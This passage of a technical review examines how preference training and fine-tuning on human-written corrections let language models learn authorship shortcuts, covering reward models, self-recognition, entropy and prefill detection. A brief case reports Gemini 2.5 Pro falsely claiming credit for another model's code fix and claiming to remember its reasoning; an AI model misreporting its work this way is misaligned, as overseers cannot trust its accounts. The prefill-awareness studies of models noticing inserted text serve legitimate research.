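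The two terms in the numerator can also cancel. This happens if annotators judge only quality, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and the model being trained can measure quality as well as they can. Authorship then adds no information about the label. Corrections are unlikely to meet these conditions, because their labels often come from authorship itself and a missing bullet point is much easier to recognise than a wrong storage time.

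More data of the same kind doesn't remove a shortcut, as Moya and colleagues prove for their log-linear policy. It reduces random error in the weights, but the weights still converge to the same wrong values. A shortcut lowers accuracy only when it stops predicting the better answer. For human corrections, this happens as soon as training on the pairs ends, because the policy's new answers include no human text.

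Moya and colleagues tested this by having a language model choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while details such as lobby size and the building's age were only correlated with them in the training data. After DPO, the model chose correctly 92% of the time on similar data. Accuracy fell to 74% when the irrelevant details no longer correlated with quality, and to 64% when the correlation was reversed. In a separate experiment, a small neural network's accuracy fell to about 25% under reversal, well below chance. Neither test involved human-written text. Moya and colleagues counter the effect with pairs of equal quality, as does *Selective Tie Learning* (2026).

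Yamamoto and Kawahara first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on synthetic text about 265 long articles and stories, then ran DPO on 52,582 pairs. GPT-5 mini wrote the chosen answers, and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones. An automatic judge rated about two thirds of the rejected answers factually correct, so ordinary DPO, which makes chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, was mostly teaching style. With the usual settings, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 56.2% to 52.8% at best, partly because the model's formatting broke down. Gentler training brought accuracy back to about its starting level.

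The effect was larger on a test of facts that change over time, such as which team a footballer plays for. There, 85% of the pairs differed only in style, like the pairs a contractor creates by rewriting a draft that was already right. Ordinary DPO lowered overall accuracy from 0.885 to 0.738. When Yamamoto and Kawahara reversed the preference on the style-only pairs and weighted them to balance the rest, accuracy rose to 0.982. The style-only pairs evidently caused the drop, although this result comes from a single training run per method.

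### Training data from two fixed sources

Xia and colleagues came closest to running the experiment with human text. They first trained a reward model for fiction on pairs in which the chosen answer was an unaltered human story. Its average accuracy was below 30% on StoryRMB, their benchmark of story preferences. They suspect that the model exploited "superficial linguistic shortcuts", and switched to chosen stories that a language model had continued from a human-written opening.

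This low score suggests that the reward model converged rapidly in training because it had learned a shortcut. A model that had learned to judge quality should have done reasonably well on the benchmark. The score isn't conclusive, though, because a reward model that has only seen easy comparisons might also fail on close ones.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied the problem more thoroughly, but with models as both sources. Some developers save the cost of a judge by having a large and a small model answer every prompt and marking the large model's answer as chosen. Curci and colleagues first calculated how well a single feature, such as the presence of bullet points, would then predict the label:

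accuracy = ½ + ½ × | rate in chosen answers − rate in rejected answers |

If 10% of the contractors' answers and 80% of the drafts have bullet points, that one feature predicts the label 85% of the time. This figure depends only on the two rates, so collecting more pairs wouldn't change it. Hiring more contractors would change it only if their average rate moved closer to the model's.

A feature can also predict the label within each topic even if it doesn't predict it across the whole dataset. Suppose the contractors use more bullet points than the model for recipes and fewer for medical questions. Their overall rates could match, but a model that recognises the topic could still use bullet points to identify the source.

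Curci and colleagues began with a preference dataset for a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Many models had written the dataset's answers, and a language model had judged them. The researchers kept the prompts but had pairs of models write new answers, and always marked the larger model's answer as preferred. Training on the original data raised the OLMo model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while training on the new data lowered it by 0.1 points, averaged over the pairs of models they tried.

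They also tracked reward accuracy, the share of training pairs in which the policy's log-ratio is higher for the chosen answer. Reward accuracy differed by about 27% between the two kinds of data. Policies trained on data from a single pair of models fitted their labels much better but did worse on the benchmarks. A wide quality gap between the two models could also make the labels easy to fit, but learning from that gap should have improved the benchmark scores.

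Length was an obvious cue in some of the data. Qwen3-4B's answers were longer than those of the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B in 82% of answer pairs. The OLMo pairs had almost no difference in length but still produced weak results. Curci and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier on formatting alone, using answers to school maths problems from two of the model pairs. It separated chosen from rejected answers with an AUROC of 0.83 for an OLMo pair and 1.00 for the other, which means formatting alone was enough to identify the preferred answer every time in the second pair.

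They didn't remove these cues and retrain, so the link to the poor benchmark scores is indirect. The original data also had a judge, which the single-pair data lacked. To separate the effect of the missing judge from that of the fixed pair of sources, Curci and colleagues drew answers from nine models, again without a judge. Average scores improved for three of the four models they trained, but remained well below those from the judged data. The fixed pair of sources therefore seems to explain part of the loss, and the missing judge may explain more of it.

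These results apply to human corrections only by analogy. Human writers vary more than a single model does, which makes any one cue less reliable. But people also differ from a post-trained model in more ways than a large and a small version of the same model differ from each other.

### Human posts against model posts

Researchers knew about this problem by 2021. When Askell and colleagues tested whether models can recognise correct Python code, they discarded the original human-written functions and compared only model-written attempts, "to avoid confusing code correctness with the task of human-model discrimination".

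They took the opposite approach in the Reddit warm-up, where human posts always counted as good and model posts as bad. Their usual format for this stage attached the label "good" or "bad" to a single post and trained the model to score the correct label higher. With these Reddit pairs, this trains a discriminator between human and model posts. The bad posts came from a model of about three billion parameters that had learned to imitate the good ones, so the two sources probably differed less than a contractor and a chatbot do.

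The results support both sides. This warm-up helped most on HellaSwag, where a model wrote every wrong answer, so a developer who saw only that gain could mistake a human detector for a better judge. The smaller gain on summarisation is more encouraging, because human workers had ranked those summaries by quality and authorship didn't determine the label. The warm-up may have taught the reward model to recognise typical faults in model writing, which would have helped it rank the summaries on merit. Recognising those faults is useful in RLHF, where nearly all the answers to be scored come from models.

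The reward models also received further training on each task after the warm-up. In other experiments, Askell and colleagues found that a warm-up on simple good-or-bad labels transferred better than one on detailed rankings, which later training often had to undo. Later training might likewise overwrite an early human detector fairly easily, if the later labels don't also depend on authorship. They didn't test this, and concluded only that human-against-model data deserved more study.

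### Reward models that prefer model-written text

In all these examples b starts at zero, but a real reward model may already favour one source. *ReMoDetect* (2024) examined a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project that had not been trained as a detector. It tended to score stories by GPT-4 above stories by people, and its scores separated the two with an AUROC of 0.928. According to the paper, this happens because developers train chatbots to produce text that reward models score highly, so the chatbots end up outscoring human writers.

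The preference was weaker elsewhere, with an average AUROC of 0.79 for GPT-4's text across stories, news and biomedical answers. A score threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts identified only 17% of GPT-4's. Other reward models showed the same preference on stories, and in one model family the larger version distinguished human from model-written text better.

*ReMoDetect* then trained the reward model to widen the gap, using the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions. ChatGPT's answer was always the chosen one. This deliberately produced the human-detector problem with real human text and the labels reversed. The average AUROC on GPT-4's writing rose from 0.79 to 0.905, although the training data contained no GPT-4 text. Adding a safeguard against overfitting and some partly rephrased human texts raised the average to 0.979. A reward model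 can therefore learn to detect authorship in a way that generalizes to other models and other kinds of writing. If the human answers had been the chosen ones, the same loss would have trained the model to score them higher.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model*, obtained a detector without training anything. They took a published chat model and the base model it came from, and scored each text by

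score = ln p_chat(y) − ln p_base(y)

This is DPO's log-ratio without the constant β and with the base model as the frozen copy. Liu and colleagues call it an implicit reward because, under the theory behind DPO, any tuned model can be read as the result of maximising some reward. With two small Llama 3.2 models, the score separated human from model-written text with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98 on the three main tasks of the DetectRL benchmark. With two Gemma 2 models, the AUROC was 0.85 to 0.88.

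The formula also resembles the ideal discriminator. Reinhart and colleagues found that base models write with grammar close to that of people, so p_base is a rough substitute for p_human. If p_chat is a similar substitute for chatbots in general, the score is roughly the log-odds that a model wrote the text. A chat model can be expected to score its own style highly, but the Llama score also worked on text from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Claude Instant, which suggests that post-training moved these models in similar directions.

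Ordinary reward models were much less consistent on the same benchmark. The reward model that *ReMoDetect* started from had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.73 on the main tasks. Two newer models barely separated the sources. One had an AUROC of about 0.51, and the other, at 0.45 to 0.49, tended to score human text slightly higher. Reward models therefore commonly, but not always, score model-written text higher.

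The effect of human corrections depends on the reward model's starting preference. Suppose b starts at −1, so the reward model favours model text, and human answers win 900 of 1,000 new pairs. If the reward model ignores quality, b would still reach about 2.2 with enough training. A short run might stop with b near zero, where the corrections have removed the original bias and the reward model favours neither source. Further training on the same pairs would push b above zero and create a preference for human text.

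## How language models recognise text they did not write

The policy wrote every rejected answer in a set of corrections, so DPO could teach it to fit the labels without learning anything about human writing. Preferring any text the policy didn't write fits the labels as well as preferring the human's answer. The two rules give different results only on text from a third source, such as another company's model, and a set of corrections contains none. A policy that can already recognise its own text has this shortcut available before training on corrections begins.

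Most tests of this ability compare a model's text with other models' answers or with web pages. A few use human writing, but none of the tests below uses human corrections of a model's drafts.

### Early self-recognition tests

The simplest test is to show a model a text and ask whether it wrote it. As Lindsey (2026) recounts in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024 that language models had some ability to tell their own outputs from those of people and other models. Fine-tuning made them very good at this, and the ability correlated with a preference for their own answers. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) reports that even the small Llama-2-7B-chat could recognise its own summaries without fine-tuning. In a later study by Ackerman and Panickssery, the chat version of Llama 3 8B succeeded on several tasks where the base version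 did poorly.

Other tests gave weaker results. Lindsey reports that Davidson and colleagues found no consistent self-recognition with a different set of prompts, because models picked whichever answer seemed best, regardless of its source. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), which used texts from ten models, most models scored below a 90% baseline when asked whether a text was their own. They almost never answered yes, even when the text was theirs. When asked which of the ten had written a text, they did little better than chance.

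A model's answers about whether it wrote a text depend on both what it can detect and its general tendency to answer "I wrote this". A model that always answers no might still process its own text differently from other text.

### Surprise and entropy

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for such a difference without asking the model anything. They measured entropy, which is how spread out a model's probabilities for the next token are:

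entropy = − sum over all possible tokens of p(token) × ln p(token)

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on web text. If only two tokens were possible, an entropy of 0.02 nats would mean a 99.7% probability for one of them. An entropy of 1.74 nats is equivalent to an even choice among about six tokens. Across model families and sizes, entropy was three to four times lower on a model's own text than on other text.

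These figures overstate the effect of authorship, because a chat answer differs from a web page in more ways than who wrote it. A fairer comparison used five chat models' answers to the same 20 questions, such as "How do vaccines work?", all in the same chat format. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If one model's answers had just been easier to predict, all five would have had their lowest entropy on those.

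G. and Lindsey propose that part of this effect comes from a loop:

1. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token.
2. The actual token arrives. Its surprise is −ln of the probability that the model had given it.
3. The model's internal activity keeps a record of that surprise.
4. If the surprise was low, the model becomes more certain about the following token. If it was high, the model becomes less certain.

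When a model writes, it draws each token from its own probabilities, so the average surprisal of the tokens equals the average entropy of its predictions. This need not hold for text someone else wrote, and an unexpected word makes the model's next predictions less certain.

To measure the fourth step, G. and Lindsey held a context fixed, added one token that the model considered more or less likely, and recorded the new entropy. The results fitted a straight line:

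relative change in entropy ≈ k × ( surprise − entropy ) / entropy + c

Suppose, for illustration, that k is 0.2, c is −0.3 and the entropy is 1 nat. A token with the expected surprise of 1 nat lowers the entropy to 0.7, while a token with a surprise of 3 nats raises it to 1.1. If c were zero, the first token would leave the entropy at 1 and the second would raise it to 1.4.

The measured value of k was about the same for the base model on web text, the chat model on web text and the chat model in a conversation, so base models already react to surprise. The value of c was strongly negative only in the conversation, which means that the chat model also becomes more certain with each token there, unless something unexpected interrupts it.

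G. and Lindsey then tested whether the internal record of surprise causes the change. Entropy rose when they shifted activity in the first half of the network towards the pattern that usually accompanies high surprise, and fell when they shifted it towards the low-surprise pattern. The model also has an internal record of its own entropy, but shifting that record changed the output by only about 0.04 nats in a chat. They don't know how the surprise record affects the output, or how much of the difference between a model's own text and other text it explains.

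### When the difference appears

A model's entropy tends to be lower on its own answers than on other models' answers, and this gap grows with each size class. There is almost no gap at about two billion parameters, and some small models have slightly higher entropy on their own text. At around 70 billion, the gap reaches 0.1 to 0.4 nats. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B has no such gap, so size alone doesn't produce it.

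To find out which stage of training does, G. and Lindsey used OLMo-3 32B, whose developers released a copy after each stage.

| Stage | Entropy on the model's own text, compared with other models' text |
|---|---|
| Base model | No difference |
| After SFT | Lower in the assistant's turn, higher elsewhere |
| After DPO | Lower everywhere |
| After reinforcement learning | Lower everywhere, by a wider margin |

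The SFT and DPO stages used text that the model hadn't written itself, so a model can come to treat its own writing differently without ever training on it. One possible reason is that SFT makes a model more confident in the assistant's turn. Its own tokens then become less surprising, which makes it more confident still. Whatever the cause, a large chat model probably already treats its own writing differently by the time a developer trains it on corrections.

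A model's own text can also produce this signal. A chat model asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting tends to settle on one food before it starts writing. G. and Lindsey started the answer for it with "Haggis is", which the model had written when asked to describe haggis. In all eight topics they tried, entropy over the rest of the answer was higher after the open question than after the specific one. The opening was the model's own text both times, but after the open question it wasn't what the model had been about to write. A human correction could produce the same reaction if its content was unexpected, even if its style matched the model's perfectly.

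### Reporting foreign text

An opening like "Haggis is" is a prefill, text that someone else places in the model's turn. G. and Lindsey also told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that researchers might have written the start of its answer, and asked it at the end whether they had. On five topics, the model gave a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 that they had used a prefill.

They then replaced the internal states stored for the user's open question with those for the specific one, leaving the answer untouched. The probability fell below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth. The replacement worked even when made after the answer was complete, just before the model began its analysis. The model was apparently comparing the text with a stored record of what it had planned to write.

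That comparison doesn't use the record of surprise. When G. and Lindsey applied only the part of the replacement along the surprise and entropy patterns, the verdict didn't change. The remaining part had the full effect. A model can therefore react to foreign text without reporting that the text is foreign, and a failed self-recognition test is weak evidence about what a training process could use from the model's internal activity.

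### Prefill awareness

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied reports of this kind in newer models. GPT-5 wrote 1,527 questions about harmless preferences, such as the choice between indie and blockbuster games. For each model, the researchers kept only the questions it answered the same way in seven wordings, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. They then inserted text arguing for the option the model normally rejects. This text went into the model's reasoning, the opening of its answer or an earlier turn. Finally, they asked the model whether it had written all of its side of the conversation.

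Claude Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for about 35% of the insertions in its reasoning, 35% of those at the start of an answer and 9% of those in an earlier turn. It never gave that answer when there was no insertion. But Opus 4.5 had itself written the insertions, on instructions to defend the other option, so the rates measure how often it noticed text that was out of character, not text by another author.

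Detection rates also depend on the question. With more elaborate prompting, Opus 4.5 caught 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. When it did, it nearly always cited the structure of the text, mainly a visible tag that marked the passage as thinking. Opus 4.5 rarely writes that tag for a casual question, so this formatting cue probably accounts for much of the high rate.

A second test had 2,772 items, made from 198 conversations in two public collections, OASST1 and HH-RLHF. In each item, a model rated how likely it was that one assistant turn came from a different source than the others. The "original" turns were unchanged. The "foreign" turns were mostly new answers by one of six models, with some paraphrases and imitations of another model's style. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80. GPT-4o scored 0.43, slightly worse than guessing.

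Wang, Mahajan and colleagues don't say who wrote the original turns. Volunteers wrote OASST1, and models wrote the assistant's side of HH-RLHF, so in some items a model's turn probably replaced a human's. This is the reverse of a human correcting a model's text, and none of the replacements was a human edit. The test also measures whether a model can spot a turn that doesn't match its neighbours, which doesn't require recognising its own writing. Scores hardly depended on which of the six models had supplied the replacement, which suggests that the successful models were noticing a mismatch rather than a particular author.

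In one conversation about crime near an address in Virginia, the assistant's messages were short and casual until one was replaced with a formal list of resources written by GPT-4o-mini. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the chance of a replacement at 85 out of 100 and cited the change in style. When it only had to continue the same conversation, its reply adopted the list's formal style and did not mention the list.

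Across 38,808 continuations by 14 models, every model mentioned tampering less than 1% of the time. A developer who checks a model's ordinary output for signs that it recognises human corrections will therefore probably find none, even if the model does recognise them.

### Style, preference and misleading cues

The insertions in the preference test could sound unlike the model or argue for an option it doesn't usually choose. To separate these two differences, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues had other models reword the insertions without changing the argument, and added insertions that argued for the model's usual choice.

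For the three Claude models, style had the larger effect on detection. Rewording multiplied the odds of "not me" by 4.7 for Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and 23 for Haiku 4.5, but made no difference for Gemini 3 Flash. Preference had more effect on what the model did next. Across all eight models in the test, an insertion that opposed the model's usual choice multiplied the odds that the model would depart from it by 6.5 to 32. Rewording had a small, inconsistent effect on those odds.

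Opus 4.5 often went back to its usual choice while answering "me", and sometimes answered "not me" but kept the inserted position. When Opus 4.5 wrote the insertions with five of its normal answers to imitate, detection fell from about 35%, 35% and 9% to 6%, 0% and 0%.

A contractor's correction can change what a draft says or how it sounds. If the contractor changes "two weeks" to "three or four days" and keeps the bullet points, the correction contradicts the model but still reads like its writing. Rewriting an already correct draft in plain prose changes only the style. If the results for inserted text also apply to training data, the model would recognise the second kind of correction more easily, although it has less to learn from it.

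Some models that seemed unable to detect anything did detect insertions when the difference in style was bigger. Gemma 3 27B flagged 1% of insertions in capital letters with many exclamation marks, but 96% of those in a babyish internet dialect. A model that scores low on one kind of foreign text may therefore still detect another kind.

In longer transcripts, attribution depended on cues unrelated to the writing. When software called Inspect reloaded messages by GPT-5.2, it added tags to them. The tags didn't appear in Inspect's viewer, but the models received them, and Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as proof that it hadn't written the text. Removing the tags lowered its attribution rate on chat transcripts from 34% to 10%. On coding transcripts the rate rose from 43% to 51%, though there were only 47 of those. Corrections could contain similar traces if the contractors' answers pass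 through different software from the model's drafts.

Success was another misleading cue. GPT-5.2 and Gemini models were more likely to identify a coding transcript as their own when the code worked. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro took credit for a successful fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and claimed to remember "the whole thinking process". A model with this bias might claim the contractor's corrections as its own, since good corrections are better than the drafts they replace.

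### Tests with human writing

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct could recognise its own writing, and included human text in the test. The model read one-sentence summaries, about 30 from each source, and judged whether it had written them. It gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 that it had written its own summaries, and a probability near zero that it had written the human text. However, it gave similarly high probabilities that it had written the base model's summaries.

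The same model also wrote summaries while playing characters, including a librarian and a pirate. Afterwards, when it was no longer playing a character, it gave a probability of 0.89 that it had written the librarian's summaries and 0.05 that it had written the pirate's. Its answer seems to depend on whether a text sounds like an ordinary chatbot, so the model might mistake a human answer in that tone for its own.

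Surprise can't be the only cue behind these answers. Llama had very low entropy on famous texts it had memorised, such as the Declaration of Independence, but it correctly classified them as text it had not written.

*AwarenessBench* (2026) matches human and model text more closely. A model continues the first 128 characters of a text, then has to tell its continuation from the human author's. The two continuations therefore share a subject and opening, as a draft and its correction often do.

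Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, ran the most detailed test on human writing. Six open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters classified texts as human or AI. The texts were German chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries, some written by people and some by other models. Laubrock also trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. The typical probe separated the two sources with an AUROC of about 0.83 on the chats, 0.97 on the news and over 0.99 on the summaries.

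The probes show that the information was available, but classifiers that only counted words did as well as the probes or better. The models hardly used this information in their answers. Many of their results were close to chance, and some were consistently reversed. After post-training, Qwen3 8B had an AUROC of about 0.24 on the news articles, which means it usually rated a human-written article as more likely to be AI-written than an article that was.

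Post-training made these answers worse in 14 of 18 comparisons. Where Laubrock could follow the stages, most of the decline came during SFT. This is compatible with the OLMo-3 results, in which SFT gave the model a different reaction to its own text, because Laubrock asked about text by people and other models and scored what the models said about it. Desai and colleagues found that the newest frontier models answer such questions far better, and that recognising their own writing had minimal effect.

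Some of the wrong answers came from applying one stereotype to every kind of text. Most of the post-trained models treated long words and nouns as signs of AI, but the AI-written chat messages had more verbs and a more varied vocabulary than the students' messages. For several models, a probe trained on the news articles also tended to label the students' chat messages as AI and the AI-written ones as human.

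Laubrock then tested whether training could teach a model to use the available information in its answers. He fine-tuned the OLMo 2 7B base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 questions about whether a news text was human or AI. With correct labels, the extra questions improved the model's answers on the newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed them on the chats. Fewer than 2,000 labels were enough to make the model use source cues, even on the chats, where those cues led to wrong answers. The ten thousand corrections in the rice example would supply about five times as many labels that depend on authorship, although they would train the model to prefer one source rather than to name it.

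## Fine-tuning directly on human-written answers

A developer can also skip the comparison and train the model to reproduce the contractors' answers. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses no preference labels, so there are none for the model to predict from authorship. But it still trains the model to make every token the contractor wrote more probable, including tokens that reflect only that person's style.

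### Why surprising tokens cause the largest changes

A language model first gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The SFT loss for one token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token in the training text. The gradient, which tells training how to change each logit, is

gradient on a token's logit = p(token) − target

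The target is 1 for the token in the training text and 0 for every other token. Training moves each logit in the direction opposite to its gradient.

Suppose the contractor writes "Cooked rice keeps for three or four days". After "three or four", the model gives "days" a probability of 0.9. The gradient on the logit for "days" is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so training raises that logit a little. After "keeps for", the model gives "two" a probability of 0.9 and "three" only 0.01. The gradient on "three" is −0.99, about ten times as large, and the gradient on "two" is +0.9. Training therefore raises the logit for the correct figure and lowers the logit for the wrong one, as the developer wanted.

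The contractor's answer also began with "Cooked" instead of a heading. If the model gave a heading mark a probability of 0.9 and "Cooked" a probability of 0.01, the gradient on "Cooked" is also −0.99, because the loss does not distinguish a corrected fact from a habit of style.

Most of the training can easily go to style. In a hypothetical 40-token answer, one token carries the correction and eight reflect only the contractor's style, all nine with a probability of 0.01, while the other 31 have a probability of 0.9. The gradient sizes on the contractor's tokens add up to 0.99 for the correction, 7.92 for style and 3.1 for the rest, so the correction accounts for 8% of the total. The imbalance probably grows over ten thousand answers, because the storage time of rice comes up once and the missing heading comes up every time. These shares are only a rough guide, because the actual weight changes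 also depend on the model's internal activity and the training algorithm.

If the model had written the training text itself, sampling each token from its own probabilities, the gradients would average to zero because each token would appear as often as the model predicted. With human text, the average gradient in a given context is p_model(token) − p_human(token), which is zero only when the model's probabilities match the contractors'.

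### Human and model-written answers to the same questions

Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, compared the two kinds of text directly. They took five datasets for which people had written worked solutions or explanations, and had GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer the same questions. They then fine-tuned two smaller chat models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B, on up to 1,000 answers from one source at a time. The results for Mistral were:

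| Training questions | Accuracy, human answers | Accuracy, GPT-4 answers | Perplexity, human answers | Perplexity, GPT-4 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 43.4% | 59.7% | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Algebra (MATH) | 20.6% | 30.2% | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| Common sense (ECQA) | 68.0% | 72.2% | 51.3 | 6.4 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 32.3% | 36.6% | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| Coding (MBPP) | 27.6% | 35.4% | 7.8 | 3.4 |

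Mistral had scored 41.3% on GSM8K before fine-tuning, so training on 1,000 human solutions barely changed its score. The gaps were smaller for Llama 2. On HumanEval, it solved about one more problem out of 164 after training on human code than after training on Claude's.

Training on human answers could also damage other skills. Mistral's score on GSM8K fell from 41.3% to 25.8% after training on the human explanations in ECQA, but rose to 46.2% after training on GPT-4's explanations of the same questions. But Llama 2 did slightly better on the other two tasks after training on human algebra solutions than after training on model-written ones.

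GPT-4 may explain things better than the people who wrote these datasets. To test whether familiarity matters on its own, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase its own answers, then put the less surprising version of each in one training set and the more surprising version in another. On algebra, Mistral reached 30.3% with the first set and 23.1% with the second. On GSM8K, the scores were 60.0% and 54.7%, while Llama 2 showed almost no difference on ECQA. The more surprising versions may also have been less clear, but the two sets were meant to have the same content, and neither contained human-written answers.

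In a second test, Mistral rewrote the human solutions in its own style, and the researchers kept only the rewrites that still reached the right answer. Training on these gave 51.0% on GSM8K, up from 43.4% with the originals, even though the filter had removed a quarter of the examples. In algebra, only 24% of the rewrites reached the right answer. Training on that small set gave 19.6%, compared with 17.4% for the matching human solutions.

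Low perplexity was not enough to make an answer useful, though. When GPT-4 expanded the human GSM8K solutions into steps while keeping their wording where possible, their perplexity fell to 2.7, nearly as low as for GPT-4's own answers. Mistral's accuracy after training on the expanded solutions was 49.9%, about ten points lower than after training on GPT-4's own answers.

### Self-aligned perplexity and the tasks where human labels won

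Ordinary perplexity can be low for text that the model would never write. Very repetitive answers are an example, because each repetition is easy to predict from the one before. Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, therefore measured how surprising an answer is after the model has seen a sample of its own writing:

self-aligned perplexity = exp( average of −ln p(token | the model's answer to another question, this question, the tokens so far) )

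The sample answers a different question, so it provides a style to follow without giving away the solution. For Mistral on GSM8K, Claude's direct answers had lower ordinary perplexity than GPT-4o's step-by-step answers (1.96 against 2.09). The step-by-step answers had lower self-aligned perplexity (2.26 against 2.45), and training on them produced the better model, with 62.7% accuracy against 59.2%.

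The 2025 study used three small models and 16 datasets. For each dataset, the method scored 50 sample answers written in each way and picked the way with the lowest average score. Models trained on the chosen answers averaged 64.2%, compared with 63.0% across all the options. On tasks where more training data made a real difference, the measure's ranking of the options correlated only about 0.42 with the true ranking, so familiarity is evidently one of several influences.

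Training on human data gave better results on some tasks where that data was only a label, such as "True" or the number of an option, with no explanation. On the passage-continuation test HellaSwag, Mistral scored 77.2% after training on labels and at most 67.4% after training on any of the model-written explanations. Labels also led to higher scores for Mistral and Llama 3 on WinoGrande, which tests what pronouns refer to, and on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ. The HellaSwag result is better evidence than the BoolQ one, because Mistral's 99.7% on BoolQ is suspiciously high for a model of its size.

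One possible reason is that a one-word label contains almost no style, so nearly all of the gradient goes toward learning the answer. But the model also learns to answer without explaining. After training on labels for DROP, a reading test, Mistral scored 7.6% on GSM8K, against 54.2% after training on GPT-4o's explanations for the same questions. Llama 3 scored 14.4% against 77.6%. Labels for SQuAD, another reading test, hurt Mistral about as much (8.2% against 51.2%) but hurt Llama 3 less (58.4% against 79.1%). Some other pairs of training and test tasks showed little or no loss.

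The advantage of model-written solutions almost disappeared with the strongest of the three models, Qwen2.5-7B. It scored 89.9% on GSM8K after training on human solutions and between 89.5% and 90.5% after training on model-written ones. Ren and colleagues observe that the choice of answers matters little when more training data brings little improvement, and Qwen2.5 already did well on this test. All three models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. A current model might show no gap on school maths but still show one on a subject where it is weaker.

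### Consistent style

Forty contractors write in different styles, which may be a separate disadvantage of human text. In *SCAR*, Li and colleagues tested this with the coding answers from StackExchange and the general answers from LIMA described earlier. They compared the human answers with two versions by GPT-3.5. For the "referenced" version, GPT-3.5 rewrote the person's answer but kept its content, and for the "direct" version, it wrote its own answer. GPT-4 rated samples of each for quality.

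After training on human code, CodeLlama-7B solved 26.6% of coding problems on its first attempt. It solved 29.8% after training on the referenced answers and 31.0% after training on the direct ones. The referenced answers had the same ideas as the human ones and the same correctness rating, 3.70, so the improvement from using them probably came from their form. On general questions, a Llama 3 model's win rate against GPT-4 rose in the same order, from 1.9% to 3.6% to 5.7%. Another language model judged those answers and may have favoured model-like prose, whereas the coding tests ran the code.

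Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to the greater consistency of GPT-3.5's answers. Consistency is hard to separate from familiarity in their experiment, because a rewrite by GPT-3.5 probably increases both. But both models they trained were base models, so human text can be a disadvantage even at the first stage of post-training, before the model has a chatbot style to disrupt.

Consistency also couldn't make up for bad content. Direct answers by the weaker Llama-2-13B-chat had a correctness rating of only 1.70, and the model trained on them solved 26.4% of the coding problems, about the same as the model trained on human code.

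Li and colleagues used these results to build SCAR, a ranking model that selects training data. They trained it to score direct answers above referenced ones, and referenced ones above human ones, provided that both answers in a comparison were good enough. In the best case, a model trained on the 0.7% of a dataset that SCAR selected performed as well as one trained on the full dataset. A developer who filtered a mixed dataset this way would tend to remove the human answers, along with any knowledge in them that only the contractors had.

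### Off-policy text and forgetting

The drop in Mistral's maths score after training on human explanations is an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities while learning new ones. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, studied how this depends on who wrote the training text. They trained chat models on one task at a time and measured the average loss in performance on the others. For SFT, they used correct answers written by the larger Llama-3.3-70B. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own answers and was rewarded for correct ones. The table gives the changes for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points. A negative loss is a small improvement.

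| Task trained on | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement learning: gain | Reinforcement learning: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, with smaller losses from SFT. Removing reinforcement learning's usual drift penalty made little difference in most cases. With a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, the model learned less but still forgot little. Chen and colleagues conclude that on-policy text is what protects the model from forgetting.

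Surprise can't be the whole explanation, because SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training still caused a lot of forgetting, even though those answers should have surprised it very little. One likely reason is that these answers stop being on-policy as the model changes. When the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, its accuracy rose to that of ordinary SFT, with little or no forgetting.

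The off-policy text in these experiments came from another model. In every comparison by Ren and colleagues, human answers were more surprising than those that models wrote without seeing a human solution. Human text might therefore cause at least as much forgetting, but Chen and colleagues didn't test it. *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent reduction in forgetting after replacing legal training data with a large general collection, but that experiment changed the subject matter and didn't compare human and model authors.

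### Human-written refusals in preference training

The most direct comparison of human and self-written targets comes from preference training rather than SFT. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways the video company Bilibili built preference pairs for DPO to get its small chat model, Index-1.9B, to refuse unsafe requests. In both, the rejected answer was the model's ordinary response. The chosen answer was either a refusal from a human-written collection or one the model wrote when given a hidden instruction to refuse.

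The human-written refusals had high perplexity under the model. Training on them made it refuse too often and caused catastrophic forgetting. Training on the model's own refusals taught it to turn down unsafe requests without these side effects, so Bilibili used those. We would expect this result if the model had learned a human detector, or simply a preference for text it didn't write, but the report gives no figures for the comparison.

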